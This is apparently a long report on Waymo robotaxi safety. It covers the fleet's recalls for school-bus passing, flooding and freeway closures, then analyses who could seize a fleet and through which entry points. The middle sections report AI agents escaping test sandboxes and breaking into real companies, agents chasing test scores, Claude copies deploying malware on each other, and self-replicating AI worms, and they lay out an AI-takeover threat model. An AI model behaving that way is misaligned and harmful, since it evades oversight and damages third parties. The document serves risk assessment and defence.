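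According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Austin's school district disagreed and told NHTSA that five more incidents had happened in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have been waiting for the update. The August release can't explain all the cases, because Atlanta's count began in May. Federal crash investigators also found that a remote assistant's wrong answer contributed to at least one case. Changing how the driving system weighs priority vehicles would not prevent that kind of error.

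In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked, covering 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said every car had the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

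The regulator's finding shows that the behaviour continued after the correction. It doesn't show that the correction was useless, because the period after it is much longer. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before Waymo corrected it, and the inquiry opened nearly a year after that. A fair test would compare how often the cars passed a stopped bus with how often they met one. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for the number of times each car met a stopped bus, along with video of any remote assistance. The same figures would let outsiders check the claim that Waymo's cars now do better than people.

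NHTSA is also investigating a single crash near a school. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo in Santa Monica struck a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked vehicle, according to the agency. The child had minor injuries. The crash belongs with the ordinary crash record unless investigators find an error that other cars would repeat.

### The flooded road in San Antonio

On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo in San Antonio came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The car detected the water and slowed down but still drove in, and the flood swept it away, according to Engadget's *Waymo recalls over 3,800 robotaxis that might drive onto closed freeways*.

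The sensors had detected the danger, so the mistake was in how the driving system responded. All the recalled cars would have responded the same way, and one storm over a wide area could put many of them in front of deep water on the same afternoon.

Waymo's new weather limits and map changes, which kept the cars off fast roads likely to flood, took effect the same day. They were quick to make because nobody had to rewrite the driving program, but they depend on Waymo predicting where the water will be. In May the company paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The April limits did not keep the cars out of floodwater, though they covered only faster roads and the later floods may have been on slower ones. When NHTSA acknowledged the recall,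 Waymo still had to provide a permanent repair.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo had trouble with road closures before it carried passengers on freeways. One night in April 2024, a car returning to its San Francisco depot reached a closed road by a Highway 101 ramp and pulled over among the cones. Human drivers and other Waymos followed it. The car couldn't take the only other route because it led onto the freeway, which Waymo then used only with a human at the wheel. Six Waymos got stuck, and a crew needed about 30 minutes to clear them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

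Waymo began taking paying passengers on driverless freeway trips in the Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, said at the time that freeway driving is "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*).

The first failures that led to a recall came five months later. On April 11, 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone, and five more did the same on April 19. Road authorities had planned these closures in advance, so Waymo could in principle have marked them on its maps. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars handled closures, according to its account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

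On May 18 seven Waymos in the Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane and entered lanes where people were working. Waymo said the driving system may have failed to recognise the construction zone, or may have given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the May incidents, described the car speeding up among construction signs while police chased it. The car then left the freeway and drove into a residential neighbourhood, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*.

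Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day and decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 cars. The recall's software update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones more weight relative to other hazards, and slowed a car when it detected that it might be in one. It also improved the cars' response to emergency vehicles in construction zones. Waymo began releasing the update on June 16, started returning to freeways on June 25, and had updated every car by June 29.

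In the autumn the cars began entering closed lanes again. Rivers reported that the documents for the next recall list eight cases between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, cited two incidents. On November 5 three Waymos entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 near Burlingame. The next day a Waymo on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing the traffic. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* gives these dates. If they and the recall documents are both right, the last three cases in the documents came four days after the Burlingame incident.

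The patrol cars on Interstate 280 were making a traffic break, in which officers weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, usually to protect people clearing a crash or debris further along. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, says he had never seen one before he drove in California, but common sense told him to stay behind the police car. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder to get past before the police blocked it. Hogan doubts it would have hit anyone, but the danger is that officers and workers would have believed the road ahead was empty.

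On November 11 the DMV barred Waymo from driverless driving on all the state's freeways, calling it an "imminent hazard". The department said the November incidents had happened despite an earlier restriction and after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. Waymo then restricted freeway trips in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 19 it filed a recall of all 4,488 driverless cars, with the freeway halt as the temporary remedy, and it had no permanent remedy by the end of the month. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, and its cars kept running on ordinary streets.

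The two freeway recalls suggest that the entries were not independent. Waymo reported 13 in the 38 days from April 11 to May 18, and 11 in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. At least 15 of those 24 happened on three days. If the spring entries had been independent and equally likely on any day, a day with seven or more would occur about once in 12 million days. It is much more likely that several cars met the same closure, or similar ones, and the program they share misread them in the same way.

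The similar totals also raise doubts about whether the June update worked, but they don't prove that it did nothing. The fleet had grown by about 600 cars, and Waymo had expanded its California service area in August. Waymo had also kept its cars off some or all freeways for part of the spring. To tell whether the cars had become less likely to enter a closed lane, a regulator would need the number of freeway miles in each period, and ideally the number of closures the cars encountered.

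### An officer hidden from view

On May 8, 2026, a police officer directing traffic by hand at an intersection signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer and the intersection looked clear, so the Waymo moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. These details come from *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* on the car-news site AutoSpies, whose account matches a shorter one in The Straits Times.

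A human driver would normally assume that an officer's order to stop still applied even after a truck blocked their view of the officer. Waymo's driving system evidently did not retain the order long enough. Waymo began sending out the recall update in mid-September and finished about six months after the crash.

Only one known collision led to this recall, but the same conditions could easily affect many cars at once. When a power cut knocks out a district's traffic signals, police may direct traffic by hand at the busiest intersections. One power cut can therefore flood the remote staff with requests, weaken the phone network they depend on, and put dozens of cars in front of officers who may be hidden behind other vehicles. Testing each weakness separately would miss this combination.

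### How well the repairs worked

| Failure | Cars recalled | First case Waymo identified | Software repair on every car | Later events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 3,067 | September 22, 2025 | November 17, 2025 (56 days) | Further incidents; NHTSA is reviewing the repair |
| Flooded road | 3,791 | April 20, 2026 | Only driving limits, set the same day | Service paused in Georgia and Texas in May |
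| Construction zones | 3,871 | April 11, 2026 | June 29, 2026 (79 days) | 11 entries into closed lanes in the autumn |
| Hand signals | 4,488 | May 8, 2026 | November 6, 2026 (182 days) | Too early to judge |
| Closed lanes | 4,488 | October 1, 2026 | None by the end of November | Freeway trips halted |

Over-the-air updates are a safety advantage. The school-bus correction reached the whole fleet in 12 days and the construction-zone update in 13. Most of the delay came earlier, while Waymo was diagnosing the problems and writing and testing the corrections. Waymo can apply new driving limits to the whole fleet in a day.

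A recall notice can come months after the repair. Between 2022 and 2024, Waymo's cars had at least seven low-speed crashes with gates, chains and similar barriers. All the affected cars had new software by late December 2024, but Waymo did not file the recall of 1,212 vehicles until May 2025, according to NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes*. Federal law requires the notice even when the repair is finished. A city that relies on recall notices may learn about a fault months after affected cars were on its streets, so it should ask the operator to report individual incidents.

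An update can also introduce a fault, as the August 2025 release did. An operator fixing an accidental fault has to balance speed against testing, because a correction sent to every car overnight could do more damage than the original fault. An intruder with access to the update channel would not have this reason to delay an update.

These failures did fairly little harm. The cars caused traffic jams, broke the law around children and drove through places where people were working, but Waymo reported no injuries from the school-bus or freeway incidents. One important reason is probably that the faults left the cars' ability to avoid collisions largely intact. Waymo told NHTSA that the sensors and pedestrian-avoidance systems kept working in the school-bus incidents. The mild outcomes are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a failure or an attack disabled those systems too.

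The freeway recalls also show how hard it is to decide when a repair has worked. Suppose a regulator wanted an incident-free period long enough that an ineffective repair would have only a 5% chance of producing it. The 13 spring entries happened on only three days. If the regulator counted them as three incidents, it would need about 38 days, compared with nine if all 13 had been independent.

Even 38 days would not have been enough. Waymo's recall documents list no entries for the 98 days between its return to freeways on June 25 and October 1, after which the cars began driving into closed lanes again. They may have met a kind of closure that was rare in the summer, or the larger service area may have brought them to unfamiliar roads. A later software release could also have weakened the repair. A quiet period doesn't show whether the cars handle closures well or just haven't met a difficult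 one yet. Tests with staged lane closures and police traffic breaks would show this more directly. The DMV has asked for evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles before it will consider letting them back on the freeways.

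## Who or what might try to seize a fleet

The failures of 2025 and 2026 were accidents. The risk of a deliberate attack depends on who would want to seize a fleet, how much skill they would need and how much access they could get.

| Candidate | Likely aim | Skill needed | Access needed | Public case against a robotaxi fleet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prankster | Attention or protest | Almost none | A rider's account | A mass booking in San Francisco |
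| Criminal | Ransom, or riders' data to sell | Moderate to high | A stolen login or an unrepaired flaw | None known |
| Insider | Revenge, money, or pressure from someone else | Depends on the job | Comes with the job | None known |
| State, through a supplier | Spying, or the power to block streets in a crisis | High | Parts, software or staff that the operator buys in | None known |
| Person using AI tools | Any of the above | Lower than before | Same as without AI | None known |
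| AI agent acting outside its instructions | A side effect of some other task | High, and the agent already has it | An internet connection, or access from the operator | None known |

### Pranksters, criminals, insiders and states

Riley Walz, a San Francisco "tech prankster", got 50 people to order a Waymo to the same dead-end street at once, with no hacking involved, as Hong reported in *A San Francisco ‘tech prankster’ got 50 Waymos ordered* (2026). The cars piled up, and Waymo disabled rides until the next morning. An intruder who could place false orders from inside the dispatch system could do the same with hundreds of cars, and could send them to a hospital entrance.

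A criminal's most obvious motive is ransom. Waymo gives about 3,000 paid rides an hour, so a halted fleet loses money quickly and its owner has a reason to pay. Criminals would probably rather stop the cars than crash them, because deaths would bring a far bigger police effort and an operator that had lost its permits after a crash would have less reason to pay.

Insiders already have access, and how many cars they could affect depends on their job. A bribed remote assistant could mislead only the cars that needed help during the shift, while an engineer who can approve a software release could affect the whole fleet.

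Some insiders could do damage just by watching. Waymo wants to operate in Washington, and Missy Cummings, who directs George Mason University's Autonomy and Robotics Center, doubts that people have thought through the security issues of remote staff seeing live footage of the capital, Colorado Politics reports. Someone who wanted to know when a motorcade had left could pay one of those staff to look.

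A state could gain access to a fleet through a product the operator buys. Waymo's newest vehicles come from a factory in Ningbo, China. SlashGear's *Waymo Senate Hearing Reveals The Real People Behind Self-Driving Cars* reports that senators pressed the company in February about its use of Chinese technology. A supplier's engineers know the base vehicle's electronics better than Waymo does, and a state can order a company to cooperate. No public evidence shows that anyone has tampered with these vehicles, but a state that had done so would have good reason to hide it until a crisis. An official can at least ask whether the base vehicle has its own wireless connection and who can use it.

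A working paper from RAND, an American research organisation, describes how an attacker could disable self-driving cars to create traffic jams or instruct them to cause accidents, according to The Sociable's *A cyberattack or software update could trigger a robot insurgency* (2025). The paper covers hackers and accidental faults in an update, but not an AI that goes rogue by itself.

### People using AI tools

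AI tools let people with less skill attempt more, though they don't give anyone a new motive. Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, has warned that attackers now use teams of AI agents to find and exploit weaknesses, as SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* reports. A person supplies a target and an objective, and the agents divide up the work. One such system, aimed at French media and education sites, developed and launched attacks without anyone approving each one. Groups backed by Iran and China have also used AI models.

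In August 2026, attackers exploited more than 20 zero-day flaws (those used before the software's maker has a fix), up from about eight a month a year earlier. The increase fits Google's warning, but these counts don't show how much of it AI caused. Price is unlikely to deter many people from using AI for attacks, since thieves sell stolen access to AI models for as little as ten cents per million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

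Varun Chandrasekaran, a computer engineer at the University of Illinois, thinks that people using AI are a bigger threat today than AI acting alone. He told the news agency AFP that this is already happening "at scale", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026). Louay Abdelkader of QNX, which makes software for cars, told Hong that AI has greatly shortened the time an attacker needs. QNX benefits when carmakers worry about security, but the academic evidence also suggests that he is right.

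### What AI agents did in 2026

Until this year, it was mostly hypothetical that an AI agent would attack a company without any person intending it. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on hacking exercises in an environment it had tried to seal off from the internet. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The agents ran code on 41 of the server programs behind its live dataset service, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*, which draws on OpenAI's technical report.

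No person ordered the attack. The agents were trying to succeed at the exercises, and OpenAI has since blamed misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system pursues a goal in a way its makers did not intend. The company also conceded that it could have acted earlier on warning signs in the preceding weeks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how the agents had worked together. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents had been in contact, so roughly 500 never joined the attack. Press reports said the agents were looking for the answers to the test, but METR concluded that they seemed mainly interested in how the test scored them. Either way, attacking Hugging Face was a means to an end, and the agents showed no sign of wanting to hurt it.

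By late September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected them. The company also sent notices where its agents might have slowed an online service or altered a public web page, so the total is not a count of break-ins.

Three other AI companies have disclosed intrusions by their own models:

- Google's models hacked three companies, according to Geller (2026), in *Google AI models broke out of sandbox, hacked three companies*.
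- A Meta model broke into another company during a security test and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a mistake by an outside testing firm.
- Anthropic's Claude models breached three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

All three companies say that someone had mistakenly left the test environment connected to the internet. This should not reassure a fleet operator much, because the models still did the breaking in and targeted whatever real systems were within reach. Meta's case is the most relevant to robotaxis, because an unauthorised change to an operator's internal systems could end up in the cars' maps or software.

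Controlled tests also suggest that the skill is real. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed an attack on a simulated company network set up by the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. The simulation had no staff watching for intruders, so the result is better evidence of the model's ability than of its chances against an alert operator.

### AI programs that copy themselves

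A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine. An ordinary worm exploits a fixed set of flaws, so repairing them stops it. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026) built a worm that uses an AI model to devise a separate attack for each machine, and runs the model on machines it has already taken over. It took over nearly three-quarters of a simulated company network in a week without human help, according to Fortune's *A new AI powered computer worm* (2026).

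Building the worm still took expertise, and the worm found no previously unknown flaws, according to U of T Engineering News' *U of T researchers demonstrate AI worm could target any online device*. With internet access, though, it could read public warnings about new flaws and exploit them before owners installed the fix. Nicolas Papernot, who led the team, stresses in The Standard's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* that a person has to launch such a worm.

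AI models have quickly become better at copying themselves. In a study published in spring 2026, the rate at which Anthropic's leading models completed the whole process rose from 6% to 81% within a year, and the rate for OpenAI's rose from 0% to 33%, according to Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Several experts still told the site it was too soon to panic.

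*AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, October 2026) considers a worm that runs on cheap household devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. Zhou and Freeman, who both work at Anthropic, think small AI models may be months away from being able to do this. Nobody could shut down such a worm from a central point.

Their experiments covered separate parts of the process. A small model set up working AI software on eight of nine types of hardware. A much larger one, GLM-5.2, spread AI software to all eight devices in a test network in four of five trials, and to seven in the other. But GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too weak to hold it, and the model it installed on them was far smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* explains that no model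 that can finish the job is small enough to fit on the devices. The Irish Times' *Anthropic warns rogue AI agents may soon hijack your smart TV* (2026) quotes Anthropic as writing, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

The worm would also be slow. Anthropic estimates that a small model would need 28 to 51 hours to set itself up on a $55 TV box. At the faster speed, Tom's Hardware calculates, infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' work, but the copies would all work at the same time. If their number doubled every three days and nobody interfered, one infected device would become two million after 21 doublings, or about nine weeks. The traffic would be easy to detect, so somebody probably would interfere. Anthropic also didn't test its models against real security controls.

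Outside experts mostly accept the direction of Anthropic's forecast but dispute the details. Chris Canal, who runs a company that evaluates AI models, would have dated the danger to around summer 2027, a little later than Anthropic does. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied worms since the early 2000s, doubts that what Anthropic showed counts as self-replication. He expects AI to make such attacks cheaper without making them new, and says that even misbehaving agents will struggle against well-secured devices, according to Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*.

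A robotaxi is a much harder target than an off-brand TV box, but a worm that infects household devices could disrupt a fleet without entering any of its cars. Papernot warns that neglected devices, which might include an engineer's home router, could be used to attack more valuable ones. Hijacked devices can also flood a service with traffic until it fails. In 2016 people used Mirai, a network of hijacked cameras and routers, in an attack that knocked Amazon, Reddit and Twitter offline for many users. A similar flood aimed at the fleet servers could cut the cars off from dispatch and remote help, and cars that lose this connection are supposed to pull over.

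### The argument for concern

The case that an AI could take control of a robotaxi fleet rests on four premises:

1. AI agents can break into company networks.
2. Fleet servers are company networks.
3. Whoever controls the fleet servers controls the cars.
4. Some agent will want to do this, or someone will tell it to.

All four have to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance of all four being true would be only 24%. In practice the combined chance would be higher because the four are linked. An agent good enough to break into a well-defended network is also more likely to find its way from the servers to the cars.

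**Breaking in.** The incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into some companies, but not that they can break into any company they choose. The Hugging Face agents weren't attacking a company that expects people to die if its security fails. Waymo can presumably call on Google's security experts, while a start-up with 50 cars can't. But Google's own tests went wrong too, so even a company with that expertise can have a badly configured network.

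**Reaching the servers.** An operator can't completely isolate its fleet servers, because riders' phones and the cars must be able to reach them from outside. But it can separate them from its office computers, so that a stolen email password doesn't give access to dispatch. Only Waymo and its auditors know whether Waymo has done this well. Such barriers may not stop an AI that the operator itself uses.

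**Controlling the cars.** This is the weakest premise, because "control" covers very different powers. The servers can send cars to a chosen place, as Walz's prank showed from outside the system. They can also order cars to park, as Waymo did during the San Francisco power cut, and an intruder with the same authority could presumably give that order at rush hour.

If Waymo's cars can refuse unsafe guidance, as the company claims, an intruder who wanted to cause crashes would have to change the driving program or deceive it. Simon, Hammi and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Vulnerabilities in Next-Generation Automotive Operating Systems*, found that carmakers increasingly build on the same kinds of operating system as ordinary computers, whose known flaws anyone can look up. They call the step from a listed flaw to a working attack on a vehicle "nontrivial and under-explored", meaning that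 it is hard for attackers but few people have studied how hard.

The motive could come from one person with a grudge and an AI tool, and Google's reports describe plenty of people who already point agents at targets. An agent acting alone is less likely to choose a taxi fleet, but it could target one without malice, as the July agents did with Hugging Face. For example, if a security company built a practice exercise around an imaginary robotaxi operator and, like Meta's testing firm, left the exercise connected to the internet, an agent could mistake a real operator for the imaginary one.

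An operator's own AI could also go wrong during ordinary work. Anthropic gave three copies of a Claude model conflicting instructions for the same programming job on a shared system. The copies released self-replicating malware against one another, according to SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware*. Anthropic says the experiment mirrors behaviour it had already seen in real use. An operator that lets AI agents work on its driving software should know what else those agents can reach.

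As of late 2026, there is no public record of an AI attacking a vehicle fleet. Tom's Guide's *A cyber compromise could potentially translate into unsafe physical behavior*, in which a cybersecurity expert discusses AI worms and cars, is about what could happen. The lack of known attacks is only mildly reassuring, because agents that can break into companies by themselves are so new.

Together, the premises support the risk of an AI stopping or misdirecting a fleet much more strongly than the risk of one driving the cars into people.

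### What cooperation between agents would add

Many agents can try many things. If each of *n* attempts has a chance *p* of success, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one works is

P = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1%, ten attempts succeed about 10% of the time and 700 succeed 99.9% of the time. The formula overstates the attacker's chances, though, because agents built on the same model tend to try the same things. If a defence has no gap that the model can find, all 700 copies will fail in the same way. A large group helps most against an operator with many small weaknesses.

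Cooperation between AI agents would matter more for timing. If someone attacks one operator on a Monday, the others can restrict access, check their software and call in extra staff by Tuesday. Agents that had quietly gained access to several operators' systems could attack them all in the same minute, leaving no time for those precautions. Police and tow trucks would then have to deal with several fleets at once, each with its own emergency contacts, instead of one company's cars.

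Breaking into several operators' systems is much harder than breaking into one. If a group of agents had an independent 10% chance against each of three operators, its chance of succeeding against all three would be one in a thousand. A shared dependency, such as Uber's system for ordering several makers' cars, makes a wider attack easier, because one break-in could misdirect all of those cars.

It is also unclear how often agents would cooperate. About 500 of the 1,200 July agents stayed out of the attack, although they all had similar tasks and the same maker. The three identical Claude copies fought each other because their instructions clashed. Agents from rival companies with unrelated tasks would have less reason to cooperate unless a person set them up to do so.

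Cooperation between agents does leave traces. METR counted more than 70,000 messages and files that the July agents had exchanged. But the agents passed them through OpenAI's own systems, where the victim could not see them, so a fleet operator can't rely on spotting a plot that forms on someone else's computers.

### Whether an AI would want cars

Many people who worry about AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that humans can't take back, would treat robotaxis as a minor part of it. A few thousand taxis are a poor way to hold power because they need charging every day, depot workers can disconnect them, and everyone in the city would notice a seizure at once. An AI with long-term plans would have strong reasons not to reveal itself for so little gain.

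Research on large-scale harm from AI hacking also tends to focus on targets other than robotaxi fleets. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published studies explain how AI hacking skill would lead to harm to society, and then models worms that destroy data in widely used software, not attacks on vehicles. Such a worm could reach far more machines than any fleet has cars.

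This is a good reason for people concerned with AI takeover to spend their time on other things, but a weaker reason for a city to relax. An attack that would be a minor part of a global catastrophe can still badly harm a city. Blocked streets during another emergency, for example, would do harm even if the attacker gained nothing lasting.

An AI might also seize a fleet to run copies of itself on the cars' computers, with no interest in moving the cars. Zhou and Freeman's household worm would be short of computing power. Anthropic estimates that two million hijacked devices would do the work of only about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which data centres use to run AI. A robotaxi's computer is far more powerful than a TV box because it has to interpret data from cameras and other sensors in real time. If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars could do a tenth of an H100's work, the fleet would match about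 450 of them. The first sign of such a takeover would be unexplained computing load or data traffic, while the cars went on collecting passengers as usual.

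## The ways into a fleet and what each one gives an intruder

A prankster, a foreign state and a misbehaving AI agent would all have to get into a fleet through one of the same few entry points. Some would let an intruder do little more than send a taxi to the wrong street, while others would let them change how every car drives. For each entry point, an official assessing a fleet should ask what an intruder could make a car do, how many cars would be affected, what defences are in place, and whether anyone has done something similar before.

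An intruder can also use one system to reach another. In 2015 two researchers reached a Jeep's brakes through its entertainment system. An entry point that gives little control by itself is still worth guarding if it leads to systems that give more.

### Ride orders

Anyone with a rider's account can tell a robotaxi where to go. That access was all Riley Walz needed to get 50 Waymos sent to one dead-end street. Hong calls the prank a denial-of-service attack, which means flooding a service with requests until it can't serve anyone else.

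Each account moved one car with a valid order, so the driving program had no unsafe instruction to refuse, and its skill at avoiding collisions made no difference. An intruder inside the ordering service would be limited only by the number of free cars nearby. If Waymo's 4,488 cars were spread evenly over 15 cities, each city would have about 300.

An operator can make it much harder to flood a street with cars by capping the number it sends there at a time. The cap works without the operator having to identify pranksters. Where another company takes the orders, as Uber does in Austin and Atlanta, Waymo also depends on that company to keep intruders out.

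### Remote assistance and the Senate hearing

At a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on February 4, 2026, Senator Markey objected that Waymo employs some of its remote staff in the Philippines. "Having people overseas influencing American vehicles is a safety issue," he said, according to SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026). He argued that their information might be out of date and that the arrangement created "tremendous cybersecurity vulnerabilities". MLex's *US Senator Markey probes autonomous vehicle companies about remote operators* (2026) reports that he had warned in a letter the day before that hostile people might physically seize an overseas centre and gain "driver-like control of thousands of vehicles".

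Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, told senators that the company's remote staff only give guidance and the car always does the driving. He said of the car, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." He couldn't say how many of the staff worked abroad. Waymo said in a letter two weeks later that about half did.

Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, was also worried and asked the Transportation Secretary to investigate. He wrote that Peña had testified to employing "remote vehicle operators" in the Philippines. But Peña had told the committee that these workers don't operate the vehicles, which is the point in dispute.

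Markey and Peña were partly talking about different things, because Peña's answer was about steering. Someone who seized a remote centre would have the same powers as its staff. At Waymo, staff can answer questions and suggest paths, but only for cars that have sent a request. Waymo's servers assign each request to an agent, so an intruder at one desk couldn't choose a particular car.

That limits the damage someone could do from a single desk. A corrupt agent who spent 30 seconds on each request and worked a nine-hour shift without a break would answer 1,080 requests. False answers to some of them, such as whether a cabin is clean, would do little harm. Someone who seized both Philippine centres might receive around half of all requests. If a centre suffers an outage, Waymo automatically passes its work to another, but this wouldn't help if the centre stayed online and kept sending wrong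 answers. Markey's phrase "thousands of vehicles" is a fair count of the cars that might ask for help over a few days, but it overstates how many an intruder could influence at once. At Waymo, "driver-like" also overstates the power an intruder would have.

The same break-in would give an intruder more control at Tesla, because its remote staff can sometimes drive a car directly. Tesla told Markey that staff can't connect to a car at will, because its software assigns the connections, and that they can start driving a car only when it is stopped.

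#### Does the car refuse bad guidance?

Waymo claims that the car keeps control and that it can refuse guidance it judges unsafe. Outside evidence supports the first claim fairly well. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a company that tests and certifies products, had audited its remote assistance programme over several months. According to Waymo's letter, the auditors spent several days at a remote assistance centre and checked whether the work was assistance rather than remote driving. They found that the programme followed the industry's best practice. This support is useful but not fully independent, because an industry consortium wrote that standard and the public account of the audit comes from Waymo.

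The NTSB, the federal crash investigator, described the same division of labour after a Waymo struck a child in Santa Monica in January. The car stopped in the traffic lane. A remote agent in Michigan called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, and the driving system drove it there.

There is much weaker evidence that a car will refuse a wrong answer from remote staff. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The driving system then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent replied "No". The car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

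The car can test a suggested path against its sensor data. But the driving system requested help with the bus because it couldn't interpret the scene with confidence, so it had little to test the answer against. Cars are most likely to accept bad guidance on the questions they need people to answer.

Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or had seen delayed information. The agent was in Novi, Michigan, which makes both explanations less likely. Moving every remote job to the United States would not have prevented this error, though it might make it harder for a foreign government to pressure staff.

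The safety engineer Philip Koopman argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* that providing "one additional input" is enough to make someone a driver, and that a Waymo could count as only partly automated while it is asking for help. Whether he is right matters more for legal responsibility than for security, because an intruder who could send that "No" would have the same effect whatever the remote worker's job is called.

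Waymo told Markey that it tests every software release to check that the cars refuse unsafe paths. The most direct way to settle the question would be an outside test in which someone deliberately sends the cars false answers, but the public evidence doesn't include one.

No intruder is publicly known to have taken over a remote assistance desk. Waymo's agents must log in with a hardware security device on a company-managed computer, and each account can use only the tools its owner has trained for. These measures make a stolen password nearly useless, but they do much less to stop a bribed agent, who has the device, the computer and the training.

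### Fleet servers and dispatch

An intruder in the fleet servers could send cars to the wrong places, halt them or keep them in their depots, without waiting for a car to ask for help. If the remote agents' answers also pass through the servers, the intruder might be able to change a "yes" to a "no" across the whole fleet, not only for the cars handled from one desk.

Waymo encrypts the connection between its cars and its servers, and each end has to prove its identity to the other. This stops an outsider from posing as the servers, but it doesn't help if an intruder is already inside them, because the cars would be receiving orders from the genuine servers. The remaining protection is the set of limits built into the driving program. The car should still brake for a pedestrian, but an order to drive to a false destination would look genuine.

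Carmakers have already left systems like these exposed. *Connected and Exposed* (Hegyi and Erdődi, 2025) describes how security researchers entered several manufacturers' internal systems in 2022 through poorly protected APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another. They retrieved location histories and personal data from thousands of cars. In late 2024, a leak at Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, exposed the precise locations of about 800,000 electric cars sold as VW, Audi, Škoda and SEAT, some of them in real time.

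The Cariad leak covered almost 180 times as many cars as Waymo owns. Nobody had to find a weakness in each car, because the data from all of them had gone to one place. According to Hegyi and Erdődi, the leak showed where cars were but did not let anyone move them. A careful designer protects the ability to send commands separately from the ability to read data. The Volkswagen case is therefore good evidence that large companies make mistakes with their servers, but weak evidence that such a mistake would let someone drive a car.

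An intruder who could only read a robotaxi operator's data would still be a serious problem. A robotaxi's location history covers trips by dozens of strangers a day, compared with one household for a private car, and the operator's records link many of those trips to names.

### Maps

An intruder who falsified the map could change where the cars go but couldn't steer them. Marking open roads as closed could strand cars or crowd them onto a few streets, and showing closed roads as open could send them into places the operator has forbidden, such as the California freeways where the state has barred Waymo from driving. The effect could cover one district or every city on the map.

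A car's sensors are the main check on its map, since they can detect a kerb or a parked lorry whatever the map shows. They detect obstacles better than rules, so if the map wrongly forbids a street, the car will find nothing on the street to contradict it. The check can fail even when there is something to detect, as when Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes.

There is no public case of anyone tampering with a robotaxi's maps. The closest comparison was unintentional: six Waymos got stuck at a closed ramp in San Francisco one night in 2024 while obeying a ban on freeways that normally made sense. An intruder could strand cars the same way by adding a false closure to the map.

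Map changes can also reach the whole fleet within a day, as they did after the San Antonio flood. That speed is useful in an emergency, but it leaves little time to notice a mistake. An operator should be able to say who can publish a map change and whether a second person has to approve it.

### Over-the-air updates

An intruder who could send the cars new software would have the most power, because one update can reach the whole fleet and could remove the rules that make a car refuse unsafe guidance or brake for a pedestrian.

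Waymo issues no software update without a review, according to Peña's *Written Testimony* (2026). The leaders of 12 kinds of safety evaluation each report on the release, and a committee of senior managers combines their reports and makes a recommendation. A board of the chief safety officer, the chief product officer and one of the two chief executives then makes the final decision.

The process protects against releases that Waymo would reject if it understood them, but an intruder who controlled the update channel would bypass it. The defence against that intruder is the cars' own check that an update comes from the operator, usually by verifying a digital signature.

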